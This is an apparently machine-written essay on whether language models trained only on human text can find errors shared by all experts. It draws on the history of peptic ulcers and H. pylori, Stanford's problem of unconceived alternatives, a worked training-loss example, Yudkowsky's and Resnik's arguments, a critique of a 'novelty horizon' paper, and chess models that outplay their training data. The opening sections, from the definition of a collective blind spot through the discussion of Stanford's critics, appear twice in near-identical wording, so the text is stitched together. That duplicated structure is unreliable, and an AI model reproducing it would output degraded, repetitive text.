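# Whether AI systems trained only on human text can discover errors that all humans share

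## What is a collective blind spot, and what does a model learn from human text?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and it gets most of its abilities from learning to predict text that people have written. A whole profession can believe something false for decades, or overlook something important, and its students then learn the mistake from their textbooks. A language model learns from the same textbooks. One argument is that such a model is unlikely to notice a shared mistake until it can act in the world and its predictions fail there, and that people should monitor its apparent errors when it does act, because some may turn out to be the experts' errors. This worry is older than computers, and there is a well-known example in medicine.

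For most of the twentieth century, doctors believed that acid and stress caused peptic ulcers, which are open sores in the lining of the stomach or of the duodenum just below it. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease and its relevance* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) traces the dictum "no acid, no ulcer" to Karl Schwarz in 1910. In 1934 Franz Alexander blamed ulcers on suppressed desires, such as the desire to be fed, and others looked for an "ulcer personality". Doctors mostly treated ulcers by lowering acid, either with drugs or with vagotomy, surgery that cuts the nerve that drives acid secretion. Three of the surgeons who wrote *Five Advances for Benign Foregut Surgery in the Last 50 Years* trained when the acid-and-stress account was still the common belief.

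In 1982, the pathologist Robin Warren and a clinical fellow, Barry Marshall, discovered the bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori*. They studied biopsies from 100 patients and found it in almost everyone who had an ulcer or an inflamed stomach. Lowering acid healed ulcers, but they kept coming back until treatment killed the bacteria. When it announced the two men's prize, the Nobel Assembly (2005) attributed more than 90% of duodenal ulcers and up to 80% of gastric ulcers to the bacterium.

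Acid did play a part, though. According to the Nobel Assembly, the infection raises acid production in the upper stomach, and the extra acid makes an ulcer in the duodenum more likely. So "no acid, no ulcer" was close to true, but the profession had missed the infection behind the acid. A *collective blind spot* is an error or omission shared by nearly everyone whose writing could have corrected it. For ulcers, those people were gastroenterologists, and what the general public thought made no difference.

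Radomski and colleagues' search of English-language papers on the causes of peptic ulcer from 1943 to 1953 gives a rough idea of how few researchers considered bacteria. Of the 162 papers they analysed, 145 contained the string "acid" and four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, three of them only in passing. They covered only papers indexed in one database, and concede that its indexing may have missed some. Bacteria had attracted more interest earlier. Researchers had seen them in ulcers as early as 1875, and Edward Rosenow later argued that streptococci from around the mouth were to blame, but others could not replicate his results. By Radomski and colleagues' count, the bacterial theory already had almost no support before 1954, so they dispute the usual account that a study by Eddy Palmer that year ended it. Palmer found no bacteria in 1,180 people, but his method could not have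 shown spiral ones.

This history complicates the argument about AI in two ways. First, the right hypothesis was in print all along, though it appeared very rarely. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) argues more generally that the written record also contains abandoned alternatives, and that an AI system could weigh them differently than people do. Second, the doctors who were wrong had plenty of contact with the world. They saw patients every day, and ulcers healed when they reduced acid. Experiments even seemed to support stress as a cause. *Restoring Psychology's Role in Peptic Ulcer* describes Joseph Brady's "executive monkey" experiments, in which changes to the animals' situation alone could produce ulcers. Observations and experiments helped sustain the error for decades before they eventually corrected it.

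### Four kinds of blind spot

The ulcer case combines several things that are worth separating, because a model that learns from text is in a different position with each.

One kind of collective blind spot is a false belief that everyone states. For example, gastroenterologists kept believing that healthy stomachs are sterile while colleagues reported bacteria in stomachs. A model trained on their papers is exposed to many repetitions of this false claim, along with a few observations that are hard to reconcile with it.

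Another kind of blind spot is a fact that nobody has measured. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, a second-year doctoral student, noticed bursts recurring at a fixed interval in the chart recordings from a new radio telescope. They came from a pulsar, the first anyone had observed. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, use the episode to ask what a discoverer needs to know. It also shows a limit on what can be learned by reading, because no study of the astronomy written by 1966, however clever, would have yielded that pulsar's position and period.

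A concept that nobody has formed is harder to identify, since the evidence for it may already be available. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* presents a thought experiment in which a system trained on electromagnetic measurements predicts the readings perfectly but never discovers radio. Predicting the readings seems to be a different achievement from having the idea, though one could object that a perfect predictor must contain something equivalent to the missing theory. More hopefully, *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points to ideas that people were unlikely to formulate but can understand once they encounter them.

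The last kind of blind spot is a value that nobody questions. If hardly any writers of some period object to slavery, a model trained on that period's text has few objections to learn from, and it is not obvious what measurement would expose the fault.

### Unconceived alternatives

The philosopher Kyle Stanford has given the fullest account of the problem of missing concepts, which he calls "the problem of unconceived alternatives". Scientists often reason by elimination, comparing how well each candidate explanation accounts for the evidence and accepting the best one. If the true explanation is not among the candidates, they will accept a false one, however carefully they compare. John Stuart Mill saw this problem in the nineteenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes him on possible hypotheses which, "for want of anything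 analogous in our experience, our minds are unfitted to conceive".

Stanford adds a historical argument. As mechanics passed from Aristotle to Descartes to Newton and on to modern physics, the evidence available at each stage also supported the later theories, which nobody had yet thought of. He claims that this pattern recurs in virtually every field, and concludes that today's best theories probably also have alternatives that nobody has thought of. Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, stresses that this is an induction about scientists. Present theories may well be far better than past ones, but it is much less plausible that present scientists are so much more imaginative than their predecessors that they have considered all the serious options.

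His main example, set out in *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, is Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin supposed that every cell of the body throws off tiny "gemmules", which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. On this view, the parent's body causes the child's body. The alternative, which is roughly the view of modern genetics, is that parent and child are alike because both bodies develop from the same inherited material. Darwin did not think of this, and he failed to see it as a serious rival even when Francis Galton proposed a version of it.

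The philosopher Ioannis Votsis, reviewing Stanford's 2006 book, objected that three theories of heredity were far too small a sample for a conclusion about all of science. Novick and Scholl, in *Presume It Not*, point out that other biologists never accepted Darwin's theory. George Henry Lewes, for instance, praised it as a way of grouping facts but complained that every element in it was an inference. Another objection is that a failure of individuals need not be a failure of science as a whole. Ruhmkorff (2011) defends this objection against two replies in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*. Stanford answers that modern scientific communities are bigger but also more cautious, because careers and grants depend on the approval of peers. He cites an experiment in which reviewers rated invented studies of conventional treatments above equally well-supported studies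 of unorthodox ones.

I think both Stanford and his critics could accept that the question about AI requires less than his argument does. He wants to unsettle belief in current science, but here it is enough that such gaps have sometimes occurred and that the writing of the time did not fill them.

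## What is a collective blind spot, and what does a model learn from human text?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and it gets most of its abilities from learning to predict text that people have written. A whole profession can believe something false for decades, or overlook something crucial, and students and language models then learn the mistake from the same textbooks. One argument is that a model is unlikely to detect such a mistake until it can act in the world and its predictions fail there. By the same argument, people should monitor the model's apparent errors when it does act, because some may turn out to be the experts' errors instead.

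For much of the twentieth century, doctors believed that acid and stress caused most peptic ulcers, which are open sores in the lining of the stomach or the duodenum just below it. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease and its relevance* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) traces the dictum "no acid, no ulcer" to Karl Schwarz in 1910. In 1934 Franz Alexander blamed suppressed desires, such as the desire to be fed, and others looked for an "ulcer personality". Doctors mostly treated ulcers by lowering acid, either with drugs or with vagotomy, an operation that cuts the nerve driving acid secretion. *Five Advances for Benign Foregut Surgery in the Last 50 Years* has three surgeons among its authors who trained when doctors still commonly blamed ulcers on acid and stress.

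In 1982 the pathologist Robin Warren and a clinical fellow, Barry Marshall, discovered the bacterium now known as *Helicobacter pylori*. They studied biopsies from 100 patients and found it in almost everyone who had an ulcer or an inflamed stomach. Lowering stomach acid healed ulcers, but they kept coming back until treatment killed the bacteria. The Nobel Assembly (2005) attributed more than 90% of duodenal ulcers and up to 80% of gastric ulcers to the bacterium when it announced the two men's prize.

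Acid did play a part in ulcers, though. According to the Nobel Assembly, the infection raises acid production in the upper stomach, which makes an ulcer in the duodenum more likely. "No acid, no ulcer" was therefore close to true, but the profession had missed the infection that was raising the acid. A *collective blind spot* is an error or omission shared by nearly everyone whose writing could have corrected it. The definition is limited to those people because what gastroenterologists published about ulcers mattered far more than what the general public thought.

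A literature search by Radomski and colleagues gives a rough idea of how widely the medical profession overlooked bacteria as a cause of peptic ulcer. They analysed 162 English-language papers on the causes of the disease, published from 1943 to 1953. Of these, 145 contained the string "acid" and four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, three of them only in passing. (They used one database and acknowledge that its indexing may have missed some papers.) The bacterial theory had once attracted more interest. Researchers had identified bacteria in ulcers as early as 1875, and Edward Rosenow later blamed streptococci from around the mouth, but others could not replicate his results. Radomski and colleagues dispute the usual account that Eddy Palmer ended interest in the theory in 1954, because their count suggests that little interest remained by then. Palmer had examined 1,180 people and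 found no bacteria, but his method was unsuited to detecting spiral ones.

Two details of this history complicate the argument about AI. First, the right hypothesis was in print all along, though it appeared rarely. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) argues more generally that the written record also contains abandoned alternatives, which an AI system could weight differently than people do. Second, the doctors who were wrong had plenty of contact with the world. They saw patients every day, and ulcers healed when they reduced acid. Experiments even seemed to favour stress as the cause. *Restoring Psychology's Role in Peptic Ulcer* recalls Joseph Brady's "executive monkey" experiments, in which behavioural manipulations could produce ulcers. Results from the world helped sustain the error for decades before they eventually corrected it.

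### Four kinds of blind spot

The ulcer case runs several things together, and a model that learns from text is in a different position with each.

One kind of collective blind spot is a false belief that everyone states. Gastroenterologists continued to believe that healthy stomachs are sterile even as colleagues reported bacteria in stomachs. Training on their papers gives a model many repetitions of the false claim and a few observations that are hard to reconcile with it.

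Another kind of blind spot is a fact that nobody has measured. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, a doctoral student, noticed bursts recurring at a fixed interval on the chart recorder of a new radio telescope. They came from the first pulsar anyone had observed. Duede and Friedman's *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery* uses the episode to ask what a discoverer needs to know. The episode also shows a limit on what can be learned by reading, because no reader, however clever, could have worked out that pulsar's position and period from the astronomy written by 1966.

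A concept that nobody has formed is harder to identify, since the evidence for it may already exist. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* offers a thought experiment in which a system trained on electromagnetic measurements predicts the results perfectly but never discovers radio. Predicting the measurements does seem different from having the idea, though one could object that a perfect predictor must contain something equivalent to the missing theory. More hopefully, *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points to ideas that people were unlikely to formulate but can understand once an AI system presents them.

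The last kind of blind spot is a value that nobody questions. If hardly any writers of a period object to slavery, a model trained on their text has few objections to learn from, and it is not obvious what measurement would show that accepting slavery is wrong.

### Unconceived alternatives

The philosopher Kyle Stanford has written about missing concepts under the name "the problem of unconceived alternatives". Scientists often reason by elimination, comparing how well the candidate explanations account for the evidence and accepting the best one. If the true explanation is not among the candidates, even a careful comparison will select a false one. John Stuart Mill saw this difficulty in the nineteenth century. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he wrote of possible hypotheses which, "for want of anything analogous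 in our experience, our minds are unfitted to conceive".

Stanford adds a historical argument. As mechanics passed from Aristotle to Descartes to Newton and on to modern physics, the evidence at each stage also supported later theories that nobody had yet thought of. He claims that this pattern recurs in virtually every field, and concludes that today's best theories probably also have unconceived rivals that fit the current evidence. Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, stresses that this is an induction about scientists. Present theories may well be far better than past ones, but it is much less plausible that present scientists are so much more imaginative that they have considered every serious option.

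His main example is Darwin's theory of heredity, which *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* examines. Darwin supposed that every cell throws off tiny "gemmules", which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. On this view, the parent's body causes the child's body. The alternative is that the two bodies are alike because they have a common cause, the inherited material from which both develop. Modern genetics is a theory of this type. Darwin did not think of this alternative, and he failed to see it as a serious rival even when Francis Galton proposed a version of it.

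Ioannis Votsis, reviewing Stanford's 2006 book, thought three theories of heredity were too small a sample to support a conclusion about the whole history of science. Novick and Scholl, in *Presume It Not*, argue against Stanford that the wider community of biologists never accepted Darwin's theory. George Henry Lewes, for instance, praised it as a way of grouping facts but complained that every element in it was an inference. Another objection is that individual scientists can fail without science as a whole failing, and Ruhmkorff (2011) defends it against two replies in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*. Stanford answers that modern scientific communities are bigger but also more cautious, because careers and grants depend on peers' approval. He cites an experiment in which reviewers rated invented studies of conventional treatments above equally well-supported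 studies of unorthodox ones.

Stanford wants to unsettle belief in current science, but the question about AI requires only that such gaps have sometimes occurred and that the writing of the time did not fill them. Darwin's case is an awkward example even of this, because Galton's rival theory appeared in Darwin's lifetime. A model with access to everything written by then would have had both the missing idea and Lewes's doubts about the existing one. If peer review does favour orthodox work, as Stanford argues, it has already affected which texts a model can learn from.

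### How developers train a language model

Training starts with next-word prediction. Developers feed the model a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every word (or piece of a word) that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The penalty for each prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual word. The penalty is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01.

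Suppose, using invented numbers, that in a collection of texts from 1950, 98 of every 100 sentences about the cause of ulcers end in "acid" and two end in "bacteria". A model that gives the two endings probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 has an average loss of about 0.10 per sentence, and no other split gives a lower loss. A model that gives "bacteria" 0.9 and "acid" 0.1 is closer to the truth about ulcers, but its average loss is about 2.26. Training at this stage therefore rewards a model for matching what people wrote. A model trained this way still gives the minority view its 2%, and may well learn what sort of authors hold it and what reasons they give.

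Developers then fine-tune the model on human judgements. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This makes the system more helpful, but it also brings in the judges' beliefs and tastes. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) gives some idea of those tastes. It reports that scientists rating research ideas favoured ideas that resembled their own and preferred probable ideas to novel ones. Similarly, gastroenterologists in 1950 would presumably have given a low rating to an answer that said bacteria cause stomach ulcers.

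The third stage is reinforcement learning on checked answers. The model attempts a problem many times, an automatic check marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the model more likely to do what it did in the successful attempts. Nobody has to know how to solve the problem, as long as the answer can be checked. In June 2025, RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* described reinforcement learning as the method behind game-playing programs and quite different from how chat models operate. That description quickly became outdated. Later that year, *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* listed frontier models that had undergone reinforcement learning after their initial training among the field's recent advances.

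Three terms distinguish these sources of correction. *Text-only training* means training a model to predict human-written text, with no feedback from proofs, simulators or the world. *Formal feedback* is a result determined by fixed rules, such as the output of a proof checker, a program test or a game. *World feedback* comes from events outside the computer, such as a measurement, an experiment or a customer's response. RAND's commentary contrasts a new theorem, which a computer can verify completely, with a prediction about a new physical phenomenon, which has to be tested in a laboratory. Similarly, no proof checker could have settled what causes ulcers. The boundary between text-only training and world feedback is not clean, because text is full of other people's measurements. A text-only model gets world feedback second-hand, limited to what people chose to measure and wrote down.

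Besides text, the leading systems of 2026 take in images, use tools such as search engines and code interpreters, and learn from checked answers. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026), though, describes contemporary systems as trained almost exclusively on language and symbols, and suggests that sustained scientific success would show that reasoning need not rest on an explicit model of the world. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind takes nearly the opposite view in a position paper covered in The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*. He borrows Einstein's picture of discovery as a leap from sensory experience to new axioms, and argues that language models cannot make that leap. Both positions go further than the evidence supports. Because current systems draw on several sources of feedback, it is more useful to ask what each source contributes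 than whether "AI trained on text" can find shared errors.

### Three grades of discovery

People who disagree about whether a model "discovered" something often mean different things by the word. In the weakest sense, the information is *recoverable* from the model, meaning that the model does not state it in ordinary use but some procedure could extract it, such as analysing the model's internal activity or sampling thousands of its answers. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) assumes that machines hold some concepts that humans lack, and proposes coining new words for them. If that assumption is right, a model could contain a correction that nobody knows how to ask for.

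In a stronger sense of "discover", the model identifies the error when asked the right question. This is an achievement, but the questioner may have supplied much of the insight. For example, asking a model trained on 1950s medical texts whether a spiral bacterium might cause ulcers gives it the hypothesis. This problem is especially acute for models trained only on old texts.

In the strongest sense of discovery, the model must both raise the matter unprompted and have good grounds. Rosenow claimed, unprompted, that bacteria caused ulcers. He was right in outline, but he had the wrong bacteria in the wrong part of the body, nobody could reproduce his results, and his theory corrected nothing. Good grounds do not require full understanding. Bell Burnell could not at first explain the odd trace on her chart, but she could tell that it differed from the rest and kept collecting data. Duede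 and Friedman use her case to show that a discoverer can do without deep expertise. By the same standard, a system that flagged a repeatable anomaly and showed its measurements would qualify even if neither it nor anyone else could yet say what the anomaly was.

There is a little evidence on what models do unprompted. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* covered nineteen ordinary chat models, five reasoning models and two "deep research" agents. The reasoning models explored a wider range of hypotheses than the chat models, but no model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, which says that a supposed effect does not exist. Human scientists proposed null hypotheses more freely. Proposing one is far short of making a discovery, but it is about the simplest way to doubt what everyone in a field assumes. A system that never does this unprompted has so far shown little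 sign of the strongest grade.

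## Why would a model trained on human text share everyone's errors?

Chat models may seldom question a field's assumptions because of how developers train them. The argument has four steps.

1. Text-only training gives a model a better score the more closely its predictions match what people wrote.
2. If nearly everyone who writes about a subject shares an error, the text contains that error, and a model has to reproduce it in order to match the text.
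3. Nothing in text-only training penalises the model for repeating the error, because training compares its predictions only with the text.
4. The model will therefore keep repeating the error until an event outside the text contradicts it, such as a failed prediction in a laboratory.

Everything the model learns from was written by people who make the same mistake, so it has no outside source to correct it. Developers also train the model to match that text. But the text may still contain evidence against the mistake, depending on what else people wrote down.

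### What the training score rewards

The invented ulcer figures show how strongly training favours the authors' view. To keep the example easy, treat "acid", the ending of 98 in every 100 sentences, as simply false, and let *q* be the probability that a model gives to it. The model's average penalty per sentence, or expected loss, is

L(*q*) = −0.98 ln *q* − 0.02 ln(1 − *q*).

The result is in *nats*, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. A model's loss is one nat when it gives the actual word a probability of 1/e, or about 37%. A model that matches the text has an expected loss of about 0.098 nats, while one that asserts the truth 98% of the time (*q* = 0.02) has an expected loss of about 3.83. Further training on the same text would push the truthful model back towards "acid".

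However, this calculation includes only the sentences that state a cause. Doctors also recorded what happened to their patients, and that depended on what really causes ulcers. Suppose some case reports describe a few patients who took antibiotics for another illness and whose ulcers stayed away. A model that had learned the connection between antibiotics and ulcers would predict such reports slightly better. If one sentence in 1,000 is of this kind, and the connection lowers the loss on each by half a nat, the average loss falls by 0.0005 nats (these numbers are invented too). The model's other predictions don't have to get worse, because it can still predict "acid" wherever an author is about to write "acid".

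So text-only training can penalise a model for missing the infection. In this example, though, that penalty is thousands of times smaller than the one for contradicting the authors, and whether training would pick up such a faint signal is an empirical question.

### Learning by failing

Richard Juggins made a similar argument in a January 2025 essay, but he starts from how any agent becomes capable. He thinks capability comes from acting, failing and adjusting, and that recorded data are a poor substitute because people gathered them for human purposes. For example, he argues that even a superb mathematician in the late nineteenth century could not have reached quantum mechanics without access to new measurements.

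One reader objected that recorded facts may contain a great deal of unused practical knowledge, perhaps enough to show how to do things that nobody has tried. Another suggested that a sufficiently intelligent system would fit simulations to its data. A simulation built from millions of identical parts, such as atoms, has few adjustable numbers, so a small amount of data might be enough to fix them. This helps explain why physics can predict so much from so little. But the argument assumes that the simulation has the right kind of parts, and Stanford's problem is that the right kind may not have occurred to anyone.

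Juggins agreed that book learning reduces the number of failures a learner needs. But he argued that most theoretical knowledge began with someone trying something and writing down the result, so a system attempting something radically new will find nothing to read about it. He did not find this limit reassuring, since a very capable system could also do great harm by mistake.

The quantum mechanics example depends heavily on when the mathematician stops reading. Johann Balmer had published his formula for the lines in hydrogen's spectrum by 1885, and Heinrich Hertz reported in 1887 that ultraviolet light makes sparks jump more easily. Classical physics turned out to be unable to explain either result. But Max Planck arrived at his radiation law in 1900, after new measurements in Berlin disagreed with the existing formula. A reader in 1890 would therefore have had only some of the clues.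 Researchers have begun to test such cases with models trained only on old texts.

### Two worlds with the same library

A stronger argument does not depend on how training works. Suppose that two possible worlds, A and B, differ in some fact, but that people in both would have been equally likely to write exactly the same text. Bayes' rule says how a reader should update the odds between them:

P(A | text) / P(B | text) = [P(text | A) / P(text | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

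The first fraction on the right is 1, so the odds after reading are the same as the odds before. A bigger model or a better algorithm would not help, because any learner that has only the text will give the same answers in both worlds, or the same spread of answers if it makes random choices. An answer about the disputed fact that is right in one world is wrong in the other. A learner may start with a preference for simple theories, which may happen to favour the real world, but then the text has not contributed to its success.

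Bell Burnell's pulsar is a good example of this argument, because astronomers before 1967 would have written the same books and papers even if its period had been a second longer.

The ulcer case does not fit this argument. If acid alone caused ulcers, the medical literature would presumably contain fewer reports of bacteria in ulcers, and perhaps fewer of patients relapsing after treatment. The argument therefore applies only to errors that leave no trace in writing. When an error does leave traces, a text-only model could in principle use them to find it.

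Weak traces can add up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of 100 reports is 1.1 times as likely to appear if bacteria cause ulcers as if they don't. If the reports are independent, they multiply the odds that bacteria cause ulcers by 1.1 to the power of 100, or nearly 14,000. If the reports copy one another or rely on one flawed method, they provide much less evidence. Palmer's negative results, for example, all came from the same unsuitable method. For the same reason, combining many sources cancels independent errors but leaves shared ones.

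### Predicting an error is not the same as making it

The main reply to the argument is that predicting a text can require knowing more than its author did. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), makes this case about GPTs, the language models behind ChatGPT. He imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The person who made the list only had to multiply, but a model that reads from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it, which is far harder. Yudkowsky doesn't expect GPTs to manage this for large primes. He also notes that the wording of a scientific paper's results section depends on how the experiment turned out, so a model has to predict the outcome to predict the text well.

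According to Yudkowsky, training teaches a model to predict people's mistakes, which is different from being prone to them. An actress who knows someone well enough can play that person and correctly guess which mistakes they would make, but she would not necessarily make those mistakes herself.

Learning to predict human errors teaches a model more about the truth when the errors vary. When pupils work out 17 × 24, some get 408, some are close, and others make a recognisable slip such as forgetting to carry. A model that can do the multiplication can better predict which wrong answers will appear. Predicting an error that everyone shares does much less to teach a model the truth. If every gastroenterologist writes that acid causes ulcers, a model can predict all of them by always giving "acid", and knowing the real cause would not improve those predictions. It could still improve predictions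 of what happened to patients. Yudkowsky's reply is therefore strongest where writers reported observations they didn't understand, and weakest where they only repeated a theory.

Yudkowsky's post also claims that the task GPTs are trained on is harder than being a human, which several readers disputed. One pointed out that the comparison means little without a standard of performance for each task. Predicting the internet almost perfectly is extremely hard, but predicting it moderately well may not be. Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant the narrower claim that the prediction task keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability. This refutes the idea that the ability of human authors is an upper limit for models, but it does not show that any particular model has exceeded that ability, or that it has done so on the questions where all the authors were wrong.

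*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that an AI is a predictor of the next piece of text in the same sense that a person is a predictor of the next piece of sensory data, so we can learn little from that label about what either can do. This is a fair warning against inferring too much from a training task, but the analogy also reveals a difference that supports the original argument. A person can sense something that contradicts what everyone believes, whereas a text-only model encounters such contradictions only if somebody wrote them down.

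### What a model says and what it represents

If Yudkowsky is right, a model could answer "acid" and still represent information that points to bacteria. A model represents information when its internal activity carries that information and its predictions depend on it. A correction that a model represents but never outputs would count as recoverable, the weakest grade of discovery.

The wording of a question may determine how much of this information a model includes in its answer. According to janus's essay *Simulators*, quoted in a comment on *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, training rewards the best possible inference about how a passage continues, so people can use the model to simulate whatever would have produced such a passage. A question that reads like a 1950 medical examination should therefore get the answer that would have passed. A prompt that reads like a sceptical bacteriologist's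 notebook might get a different answer, although whoever wrote the prompt would have supplied part of the idea.

There is some evidence that a model's statements can differ from its internal representations. The linguist Philip Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, cites a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which models described African Americans in positive terms when asked directly, but still showed prejudice based on dialect. In that study, though, the models' representations were more prejudiced than their statements. The finding makes it unsafe to judge a model only by its answers, but it does not show that models internally represent truths that the people who wrote their training text missed.

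Resnik and Yudkowsky start from nearly the same premise. Resnik thinks it would be "shocking" if a model could predict human language this well without capturing important parts of the process that produces it. But he emphasises that people's minds contain stereotypes and misinformation as well as grammar and common-sense physics, so a model that captures the process behind their writing will capture these too. He concludes that harmful bias is an inevitable result of how developers currently design language models.

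Resnik gives three statements about nurses that he takes to be true in the United States today: they are healthcare workers, they are likely to wear blue at work, and they are likely to wear a dress on a formal occasion. The first is part of what "nurse" means, while the other two only happen to be true. Using the one about dresses to guess who at a party is a nurse would often be objectionable. Resnik argues that a language model has no basis for telling these statements apart, because all three are just patterns in the text.

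Resnik's claim is too strong for his own example. People have written a great deal about gender stereotypes and very little about the injustice of assuming that nurses wear blue, so the two statements are discussed differently in the text. Resnik accepts that models can describe such distinctions, but he doubts that their underlying representations reflect them. His argument is more convincing for a blind spot that everyone shares, because by definition there is little or no critical writing about it to learn from.

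Fine-tuning on human judgements does not obviously solve the problem either. As Resnik points out, it replaces the biases of an enormous number of writers with those of a much smaller group of judges. The usual method also penalises the model for moving too far from its original training, because without this penalty it can start to produce gibberish that scores well. An error that the judges share with the writers would therefore survive both stages of training.

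Resnik acknowledges that he has no proof that models fail to encode the distinctions he cares about. He also lists assumptions that could stop being true, including that a model's original training includes no evidence from outside text. If developers add such evidence, he says, his conclusion that bias is inevitable could change. His paper is therefore a good argument that text-only training does not by itself separate what is true from what people habitually write, but it doesn't settle how much of the difference a model can infer from the text.

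### The novelty horizon

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, attempt to state the limit formally. They characterise a model by the date of its latest training data, the region that its training examples occupy in some mathematical space, and the conditional probabilities it has learned. A task lies beyond the model's "novelty horizon" if it meets at least one of three conditions:

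- It requires an output outside the *convex hull* of the training examples, meaning the set of all weighted averages of them.
- It requires causal reasoning that the learned probabilities do not encode.
- It concerns information that became available only after the training data end.

The paper presents this as a bound that predicts when models will fail, but it builds the failure into the definition by treating "beyond the horizon" as equivalent to "cannot reliably perform". It contains no theorem that derives one from the other. To justify the condition about the convex hull, it states that a language model can only interpolate, which is the point in dispute. It also doesn't specify which space to use, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any new passage tends to fall outside the convex hull of the earlier ones, including ordinary passages that models handle easily. The disagreement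 about causal reasoning is over how much of it a model can learn from text, since few people would deny that a model fails when it needs reasoning it has not learned.

The experiment in the paper does not repair this. Kimuya and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, to write programs that would generate data for a short circuit with protective diodes. In one condition they gave it only the nominal voltages and currents, and in the other they gave it the full experimental procedure. They then compared the results with real measurements from an earlier study:

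| 2.5-volt setting | Mean voltage | Mean current |
|---|---|---|
| Model given nominal values only | 2.501 V | 50.014 A |
| Model given the full procedure | 0.0535 V | 4.893 A |
| Real measurements | 0.913 V | 8.462 A |

Both programs got the numbers badly wrong. But the model in the first condition had not been told about the diodes, so its error shows little about its grasp of physics.

The paper's most striking figure is misleading. For each dataset, Kimuya and colleagues checked how far the listed resistance differed from voltage divided by current. The typical discrepancy was about 0.006 ohms in the real data and about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms in the data from the model that had only the nominal values. They interpret this near-perfect agreement as a violation of how real measurements behave. But the model's program calculated resistance by dividing voltage by current, so the check could measure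 only rounding error. They also describe the difference between 125.1 and 7.72 watts as three orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of about 16. And they argue that the circuit's nonlinear behaviour puts the task beyond the horizon, but later say that the recorded behaviour is mainly linear.

The poor result with the full procedure is still a failure, and a good reason not to use a language model in place of an experiment. Some of the information the model lacked, such as the exact resistance of the contacts in one circuit, was not available to any reader, and the two-worlds argument covers that case without a horizon. But inventing realistic measurements is a different task from noticing that published measurements conflict with an accepted theory. A model that is bad at the first could still have found the bacteria in the ulcer literature.

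## Which human errors does a model correct, and which does it repeat?

Language models correctly answer many questions that a lot of people get wrong. They can do this without special insight because they learn from many authors, and some of the authors' mistakes cancel out. Combining sources tends to remove *independent errors*, which one author makes and most others do not. It leaves in place *shared errors*, which many authors make in the same direction, and can even strengthen them.

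### Averages and votes

Suppose that *n* people estimate the height of a tower. Each person's error has variance *s*² (the average squared error), and *r* is the correlation between any two people's errors. If the errors are unrelated, *r* is 0, and if everyone makes exactly the same error, *r* is 1. The variance of the average estimate is

*s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

This comes from adding *n* variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rs*², then dividing by *n*². The (1 − *r*)/*n* term shrinks as the number of people grows, but the *r* term stays the same.

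With 1,000 people and *r* = 0, the variance falls to *s*²/1,000, so the typical error of the average is about 3% of one person's. With *r* = 0.3, perhaps because many of them relied on the same faulty map, the variance falls only to 0.3007*s*², and the typical error is about 55% of one person's. Adding another million people would barely reduce it, because at that correlation the variance can't fall below 0.3*s*², however large the crowd. Averaging just four people whose errors are unrelated gives a lower variance, 0.25*s*².

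A majority vote can be wrong much more often than the individual voters. If 101 people answer a yes-or-no question independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time when each person has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 2% of the time when each has a 40% chance.

Real sets of questions mix the two cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people are right 70% of the time on three quarters of the questions, but only 30% of the time on the rest, where a common misconception misleads them. Each person scores 60% overall. The majority gets nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so it scores about 75%. On a misleading question, a person chosen at random is more likely to be right than the majority.

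### Chess models that outplayed their sources

A model trained only to imitate people can benefit from this kind of vote. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three versions of a small language model on games from the chess website Lichess, using only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data gave the moves as text, together with the result, but didn't include the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three strengths. A model lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

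The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Under the standard rating formula, a player with a 500-point advantage should score about 95%, so the first model was far stronger than any player it was trained on. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them.

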